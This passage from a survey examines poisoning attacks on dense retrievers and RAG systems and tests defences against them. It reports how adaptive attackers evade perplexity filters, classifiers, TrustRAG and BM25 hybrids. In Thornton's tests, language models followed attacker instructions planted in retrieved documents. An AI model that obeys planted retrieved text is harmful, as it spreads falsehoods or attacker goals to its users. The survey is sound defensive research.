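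*Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) also found that generated negatives worked less well than ones selected from a real collection. Many of the generated negatives were so similar to the relevant passage that they may have been relevant themselves. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025) has a language model write four passages for each query at different levels of relevance, instead of simply dividing passages into relevant and irrelevant. These levels depend on how well a passage answers the query, whereas Chen and colleagues' order depends on how much text they removed.

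### Training against falsehoods and reversed claims

The sensitivity condition doesn't cover false key passages. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) trained a small retriever on them directly. A language model rewrote relevant passages with invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning, and the retriever learned to score each rewrite below the original.

An attack counted as successful if a false passage outranked the true one and misled the language model. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 10.1% to 7.2%. When 5% were poisoned, it rose from 6.1% to 9.1%. Each test had 33 to 190 queries open to attack, so a three-point difference is only one to six queries, and the results don't show a reliable effect in either direction. Every false passage was a language model's rewrite of an original text, so the retriever could have learned to spot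 the rewriting style, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Reversed claims are easier to test, because the query determines which version is right. In NevIR, a 2023 benchmark, two documents differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked, and each has its own query. A retriever scores a point only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing would score 25%. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) found that most dense retrievers scored below 25%, because they ranked the same document first for both queries.

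Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 such pairs raised the retriever multi-qa-MPNet from 11.1% to 50.1% on NevIR. But it ruined ordinary search. The mean reciprocal rank on a sample of MS MARCO fell to 0.06, and the retriever began to return pages about the wrong famous people. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose when to stop training based on performance on both tasks, the retriever kept 48.9% on NevIR and reached 0.20 on MS MARCO. Fine-tuning also didn't help the retriever with queries that exclude something ("What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"); only a reranker improved on those.

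*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) reports that training on a separate set of generated examples quickly improved retrievers' scores on NevIR, so some of what retrievers learn transfers between similar tests. Training on NevIR's own examples still gave a higher final score.

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) trained a model on something close to both halves of the sensitivity condition. Adeola paired each of about 83,000 texts with a reworded version that keeps the facts and a near-copy that changes one fact, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. The model should place the reworded version closer to the original than the near-copy. It did so in 0.4% of cases before training and 29.4% afterwards.

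The test is severe because the reworded versions are about five times as long as the originals. Training moved the comparison in the right direction in 98.5% of cases, but usually not far enough to reverse it. Training also made different texts harder to tell apart. When the model searched a large pool for other versions of a text, its precision fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. The model has only 80 million parameters, and Adeola compared texts with each other, not queries with documents.

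### Learning from manipulated documents

Training on one attack's output can help slightly against that attack. Li and colleagues used their 2025 method, which works from the embedding back to words, to make 7,000 nonsense documents, then fine-tuned SimLM with these as negative examples. The attack's rate of placing its document first fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, so a success rate of 40% would drop to about 37%. Search quality rose by 0.002. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they tested only the attack that had produced the training data.

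The retriever's own mistakes may be a more promising source of examples. In *RePair*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied searches that match images with captions. They found wrong results that the model ranked high, changed only the detail that made each one wrong, and trained on both versions. This improved search more than other ways of generating examples did, and it used 26% to 75% fewer examples. A document that an attacker has successfully modified is also a wrong result with a high rank, so the same approach could use such documents, but Liu and colleagues didn't try this.

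Training fixes some insensitivities more easily than others. Yu and colleagues almost removed position bias by spreading the answers evenly through the training passages. Position is a single property that a developer can balance in advance. But a misleading passage can differ from the key passage in any fact, name or negation, and training on one kind of difference has mostly helped only with that kind.

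### Whether sensitivity protects against attacks

If Chen and colleagues are right, retrievers that respond more to decisive changes should be harder to manipulate. But they compared each model only with its own retrained version, and the extra training changed several things at once. NevIR offers a rough check, because van den Elsen and colleagues used it to test several retrievers that other researchers had attacked.

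| Retriever | Both queries right on NevIR | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.0% | HotFlip, all queries, 50 passages: 0.0% |
| multi-qa-MPNet | 11.1% | GASLITE, one topic, one passage: 24.7% |
| all-MPNet | 8.1% | GASLITE, one topic, one passage: 5.0% |

GTE resisted HotFlip completely but did worse than guessing on NevIR. All-MPNet was much harder to attack than multi-qa-MPNet but responded slightly less to negation. A retriever can therefore resist a particular attack without being sensitive to a change that reverses a document's meaning. However, negation is only one such change, and these three scores are all so low that we can infer little from them about what a truly sensitive retriever would do.

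The fine-tuned multi-qa-MPNet would allow a better test. It gets about half of the NevIR pairs right, and GASLITE's success rate on the original model is known. Running GASLITE on the original, the fine-tuned version, and a control fine-tuned on ordinary data would show whether a large gain in sensitivity makes a retriever harder to manipulate.

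## Which defences hold up when the attacker adapts?

A defence can look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defence for RAG systems against an adaptive attacker, who knew how the defence worked. The attacker adapted only minimally, yet the defence did considerably worse than the non-adaptive results had suggested.

Many defences work poorly even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) evaluated 13 attacks and seven defences and concluded that current defences do not protect RAG systems robustly.

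### Perplexity and vector-length filters

The simplest defence is to remove odd-looking passages before anyone searches the collection. A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds improbable, and a vector-length filter removes passages with unusually long embeddings. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested both against the GASLITE attack, with ten planted passages per topic. They set each threshold at the highest value among genuine passages, so the filters removed no genuine text, and both still caught the basic version of the attack.

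Ben-Tov and Sharif then adapted the attack to each filter. Against E5, the versions made to pass the perplexity filter kept most of their success. The vector-length filter held up better on the fine-tuned Contriever, where the adapted passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with 99.9% for the basic attack without a filter. An attacker who shortens the vectors loses most of the advantage on Contriever, but the filter does not protect a retriever that uses cosine similarity.

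A stricter threshold would probably stop more of the adapted passages, but it would also reject some genuine ones. In a collection of millions, a single strange but genuine page can set the highest perplexity, and a threshold set at that level lets through adapted passages with quite high perplexity.

Some attacks pass a perplexity filter without being adapted to it. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured the perplexity of documents from Natural Questions before and after several attacks. The original documents averaged 143. Adding a copy of the query lowered the average to 119, and having a language model paraphrase the document for the attacker lowered it to 74. HotFlip raised it to 5,726 when the target was ANCE, but the HotFlip documents for a multilingual version of E5 averaged only 113. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would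 therefore miss most of these documents. Such a filter also does not reliably separate genuine documents from the nonsense texts in the 2025 attack by Li and colleagues, because their perplexities overlapped on a collection of Quora questions.

### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

A classifier can learn to recognise manipulated passages from examples. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers on the same kinds of examples of inserted queries and keywords, but used ordinary inserted sentences for one and hateful ones for the other. The table shows both classifiers' results on four collections.

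| Collection | Genuine passages flagged: trained on ordinary sentences | Trained on hateful sentences | Inserted ordinary sentences missed: trained on ordinary sentences | Trained on hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 queries | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 26.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 3.2% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 12.9% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 23.7% |

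The two classifiers differed only in the inserted sentences they were trained on. The one trained on ordinary sentences worked well on most collections but missed about one in eleven manipulated passages in TREC-COVID. The other wrongly flagged an eighth of the genuine passages in FiQA, which Tamber and Lin attribute to coarse language in its user-written posts. It also missed 11.6% of inserted queries on SciFact, compared with 0.3% for the first.

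Even a low false-alarm rate affects many genuine passages in a large collection. If a detector wrongly flags 1.2% of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, about 106,000 genuine ones must be removed or reviewed, perhaps to find ten that an attacker planted. Checking only the documents retrieved for each query would greatly reduce that number but add work to every search.

Tamber and Lin also gave the language model GPT-4o stricter instructions for judging relevance. These required the lowest grade for passages with irrelevant harmful content and ruled out the top grade for passages with unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with hateful sentences that received one of the top two grades fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. For passages with ordinary sentences, the share given the top grade fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, but 89.5% still received one of the top two, partly because the instructions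 allowed the second-highest grade for these passages.

The stricter instructions also made GPT-4o agree less with human judges, raising its average error on the four-point scale from 0.56 to 0.64. Tamber and Lin did not test attacks adapted to the classifiers or to the new instructions. They cite earlier work in which classifiers detected only the kinds of manipulation included in their training data.

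### Filters that check the retrieved documents

Many filters examine a RAG system's retrieved documents just before the language model reads them. Researchers often test these filters against PoisonedRAG, an attack that inserts five passages for each target question. Its published code starts every passage with a copy of the question, followed by text that supports a false answer.

Some filters may be detecting that copied question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, removed it from the original passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions. But a filter called RAGuard (unrelated to the system of the same name by Kumar and colleagues) missed 76.3% of them, up from 19.1%. It compares the perplexity of a document's two halves and checks whether the document is unusually similar to the query, so removing the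 question removes much of what the filter relies on to detect the passages.

TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of suspiciously similar documents, depended less on the copied question. Its published code removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when they didn't. It also removed about 12% of the genuine passages. But when Kumar and Sahaym added meaningless filler to the planted passages in a medical collection, where they had been much shorter than the genuine ones, the share that TrustRAG's clustering step missed rose from 0% to 82.7%.

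An attacker can easily make these changes without access to the retriever or the filter. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that eight used planted passages containing the target question. Another five used passages of unusual length or with obvious repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report how many genuine documents the defence removed at the threshold it would use in practice. A high detection rate means little without that figure, because a filter can catch every attack by removing every document.

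A filter's threshold can also stop working even when the filter still ranks planted documents as more suspicious than genuine ones. Suppose planted documents used to score 0.9 for suspicion and now score 0.4, while genuine ones score 0.1. A filter that removes everything above 0.5 would now miss all the planted documents. A similar failure happened with a classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained. After they lengthened the medical passages, a randomly chosen planted document still had a 95.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, but the filter missed 98.6% of planted documents. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the share missed to 32.1%, but an operator would first have to notice the problem.

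They also attacked this classifier adaptively, using only its decisions to accept or reject a document. It accepted 97.7% of the adapted documents. The experiments used only 40 test questions per collection, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Training on attacked documents

PIAT is a refinement of adversarial training from *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023), made for the kind of model that usually serves as a reranker. Its loss has two parts:

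$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nat}}$ is an ordinary ranking loss on labelled queries and documents. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much the model's ranking changes when attacked documents replace the clean ones, so it needs no new relevance labels. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. A model could make $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ zero by giving every document the same score, since no attack could change that score, but it would be useless for search. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model becomes steadier under attack but worse at ordinary ranking.

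In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks still lowered DPR's search quality after training with PIAT. PIAT also needs examples from an attack, and strong attacks are slow to run. Li and colleagues trained on 7,000 examples in 2025, which took roughly 230 hours of computing at about two minutes each. GASLITE takes up to 55 minutes per passage, so the same number could take about 6,400 hours. Developers are therefore likely to train on weaker attacks than the ones they most need to resist.

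Training on those 7,000 examples reduced the attack's success rate by a relative average of only 7.9%. On the 2019 MS MARCO queries, where a nonsense document had outranked at least one relevant document 98.4% of the time, a reduction of that size would leave the rate at about 91%. Kumar and colleagues also warn that adversarially trained retrievers depend on the synthetic poisoned examples used in their training.

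Training a model to spread its embeddings more evenly is another option, but it did not consistently help a small Qwen3 model against altered queries.

### A guarantee against word substitutions

CertDR, a 2022 defence designed for rerankers, replaces the question of which attacks have failed so far with a mathematical guarantee. It uses randomised smoothing, which scores many randomly altered copies of a document and averages the results:

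$$\bar s(q,d)=\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[s(q,R(d))\bigr]$$

Here $R(d)$ is a copy of the document with some words randomly replaced by synonyms. If an attacker changes "doctor" to "physician", the random copies of the original and edited documents will often be the same, because the two words share many synonyms. The average score therefore can't change much.

A simplified version of the bound shows how the guarantee works. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the random replacements for an original word and its substitute overlap by at least a share $o$. After $m$ substitutions, the smoothed score can rise by at most

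$$1-o^m$$

Suppose a document has a smoothed score of 0.60 and the tenth result has 0.80. If $o=0.95$, three substitutions can add at most 0.14, so the document can't enter the top ten, whatever words the attacker picks. Five substitutions could add as much as 0.23, which exceeds the gap of 0.20, so the guarantee no longer holds. With the 50 substitutions that MCARA allows, the bound is 0.92, which rules out almost nothing. The attack might still fail, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

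In practice, the system has to estimate the average from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. A reranker also has to score all these copies for every query. A retriever that uses the dot product could avoid this extra work during a search, because

$$\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[q\cdot f(R(d))\bigr]=q\cdot\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(R(d))\bigr]$$

where $f$ produces the embedding. The system could calculate the average embedding once and store it. But many competing documents have very similar scores, so even a small possible increase could be enough to break the guarantee.

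The guarantee covers only a bounded number of substitutions from an agreed list of synonyms. Adaptive attackers can't break a correct guarantee, but they can use an attack it doesn't cover, such as adding a sentence, appending a document or planting a new passage.

### Scoring documents in fragments

Pathmanathan and colleagues' RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every group of a given size. With five fragments in groups of three, that gives ten averages per document. The system then runs ten searches, each using one average per document, and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

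Suppose an attacker has inserted text into two of the five fragments. Of the ten groups, one contains neither poisoned fragment, six contain one and three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging neutralises a single poisoned fragment, so only the three groups containing both are harmful. If the attacker poisons three fragments, seven groups contain at least two of them, and most groups are harmful. In a planted passage made entirely of optimised text, all five fragments are poisoned. By this argument, the defence protects better against a short insertion in an ordinary page than against a passage written from scratch.

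RAGMask, their other method, hides one stretch of a retrieved document at a time. If hiding it makes the score drop by more than a set amount, RAGMask leaves it hidden and recalculates the document's rank. This targets documents whose scores depend on a few inserted words, but a good document's score may also depend heavily on the one passage that answers the query. Chen and colleagues' counterfactual training is meant to strengthen that dependence, so the two methods could work against each other.

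In tests on four retrievers, RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the success of attacks that used gradients, copied queries or paraphrased documents. RAGMask did less harm to ordinary search, while RAGPart was slightly better at stopping attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues designed the paraphrasing attack to test their defences, but it optimises against the retriever, not against the defences.

They argue that attackers would struggle to adapt to RAGPart because they would need a fragment with an unusually long vector. This argument is weaker for Contriever, since HotFlip has produced documents for it with vectors about five times as long as genuine ones. They suggest filtering by vector length, which would help. Neither method can stop a relevant falsehood such as "The capital of France is Berlin".

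### Testing whether a match is stable

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, test how stable the match between a query and a passage is. Their idea is that an optimised passage often depends on a delicate combination of words, while a genuine match has broader support. For each pair, they run the retriever 20 times with small random disruptions, such as hiding some tokens. Each run produces a gradient $g_r$, which shows how the score would respond to changes in a few of the model's weights. One of their two measures of stability is, apart from a tiny constant,

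$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\left\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

where $R$ is the number of runs. If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), the result is 1. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), it falls to 0.71. ProGRank lowers the scores of passages with unstable gradients, mainly those near the top of the list.

Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank with three attacks on three collections of questions. Without a defence, the language model gave the attacker's answer to an average of 68% to 88% of questions, depending on the collection. With ProGRank, this fell to between 0% and 3.3%. When they adapted the attacks to ProGRank, the rate was still only 1.6% to 4.9%.

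This is the strongest adaptive result among the defences covered here, but the test was small, with only 50 genuine passages per query. The same researchers designed the defence and the adaptive attacks. All three attacks used optimised tokens, which ProGRank is meant to detect. A fluent false passage might match the query as stably as a true one.

ProGRank also took 4.7 seconds per question, too slow for most web searches. When there was no attack, it lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, but raised the share of exact answers from 17.5% to 22.5% on NQ.

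### Adding BM25 or a reranker

A system can combine a dense retriever with BM25, so that a document has to do well on both to rank high. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, used the weighted sum

$$\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

where $\hat v$ is the dense retriever's score and $\hat b$ is BM25's, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 for every query. Suppose a planted document scores 1.0 with the dense retriever and 0.1 with BM25, and a genuine one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The dense retriever alone ranks the planted document first. With $\alpha=0.5$, the genuine one wins by 0.85 to 0.55.

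Thornton planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security. An attack succeeded if both documents in a pair reached the top five. With the dense retriever alone, 19 of 50 attacks succeeded. After BM25 was added, none succeeded at any of three values of $\alpha$. Inserting keywords into the documents didn't help the attacker.

When Thornton optimised the documents for both scores at once, the attack succeeded in 20% to 44% of trials. These trials used a sample of 2,000 documents, so the planted documents competed with far fewer others and the rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 38%. The trials do show that an adaptive attacker can get past the combination.

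How well the defence works also depends on the collection. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless queries, which would make them easier to notice. But an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed would have succeeded in every trial.

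BM25 is useful when an attack exploits something only the dense retriever responds to. Kumar and colleagues found that their false rewrites of relevant passages succeeded against BM25 only 1.1% of the time, even when they had poisoned 30% of the examples. BM25 is less useful against an attacker who knows the query and can copy its words, because copying them raises both the BM25 and dense retrieval scores. Many systems already combine the two methods to improve ordinary search, so the extra protection may add little burden.

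A reranker also gives the attacker a second model to fool. Reranking removed most of MCARA's effect, but the later attacks EMPRA and CRAFT showed that text written to target a reranker can often mislead it. None of these studies optimised a single document against both a dense retriever and a reranker.

### Limiting who can add documents

An attacker who can't add or edit documents can't carry out any of these attacks. A company can restrict its internal collection to approved authors, but a search engine for the open web can't do this without losing most of its content. Restrictions fail if an attacker takes over a trusted account or an approved source copies text from an unapproved one.

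A limit on how many documents one person can add would help less, because even a single GASLITE passage often reached E5's top ten for queries on a topic. The attacker could also open more accounts.

There is little experimental evidence on using a document's source to judge whether to trust it. Kumar and Sahaym included source identities in one version of their filter, but they had invented the identities, which separated planted from genuine documents perfectly. They therefore don't count the results as evidence that the method detects attacks.

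### Checks by the language model

A RAG system can also limit the damage after retrieval. One certified method has the language model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. If six of ten documents support the right answer and three are planted, a majority vote gives the right answer. But if only two support it and the other five don't help, the answer from the three planted documents gets the most votes.

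Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise this method for assuming that each good document is enough to answer the question and that the retriever finds plenty of them. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from two articles, so answering from each document separately would often fail even without an attack. The system must also run the language model once for each document.

Some language models resist harmful retrieved text better than others. In Thornton's tests with 15 attacks per model, GPT-5.3 gave the attacker's instructions in seven cases and Llama 4 in 14. All the models received the planted documents directly, so retrieval does not explain the difference.

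*SilentRetrieval* (2026), which introduces another attack, found that simple filters alone were insufficient and that combining defences at the retrieval and answering stages gave the best protection. But each added defence can also cause new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's target into some other answers. A lower attack success rate also doesn't mean the answers are correct. With ProGRank on HotpotQA, the language model almost never gave the attacker's answer, but it gave the right one only 39% of the time.

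### Results by defence

The results below come from different attacks, collections and definitions of success, so they don't show which defence is best. "Partly" means the researchers removed a known weakness from the attack without optimising it against the defence.

| Defence | Attack tested | Adaptive test? | Remaining success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, E5 | GASLITE, ten passages on a topic | Yes | Most of the original success |
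| Vector-length filter, fine-tuned Contriever | GASLITE, ten passages on a topic | Yes | In the top ten for 9.6% of queries |
| Classifier trained on ordinary sentences | Inserted queries, keywords and sentences | No | 0% to 12.7% of passages missed, depending on collection and attack |
| GPT-4o with stricter instructions | Ordinary sentences in relevant passages | No | About 90% in the top two grades |
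| RAGuard filter | PoisonedRAG without the copied question | Partly | 76.3% of passages missed |
| TrustRAG, clustering step | Lengthened medical passages | Partly | 82.7% of passages missed |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | Documents adapted to its decisions | Yes | 97.7% of documents accepted |
| PIAT, on DPR | Spamming, PRADA, PAT and MCARA | None reported | Search quality fell by 10.7% to 14.8%; no success rate |
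| Adversarial training, SimLM | Li and colleagues' 2025 attack | None reported | About 92% of the original rate |
| CertDR, on DPR | Spamming, PRADA, PAT and MCARA | Guarantee for bounded substitutions only | Search quality fell by 12.4% to 17.3%; no success rate |
| RAGPart and RAGMask | Gradient-based attacks, copied queries and paraphrases | Not against the defences themselves | Lower for every attack tested |
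| ProGRank | Three attacks with optimised tokens | Yes | Attacker's answer given to 1.6% to 4.9% of questions |
| Dense retriever with BM25 | Pairs of documents optimised for both scores | Yes | Both documents in the top five in 20% to 44% of trials |
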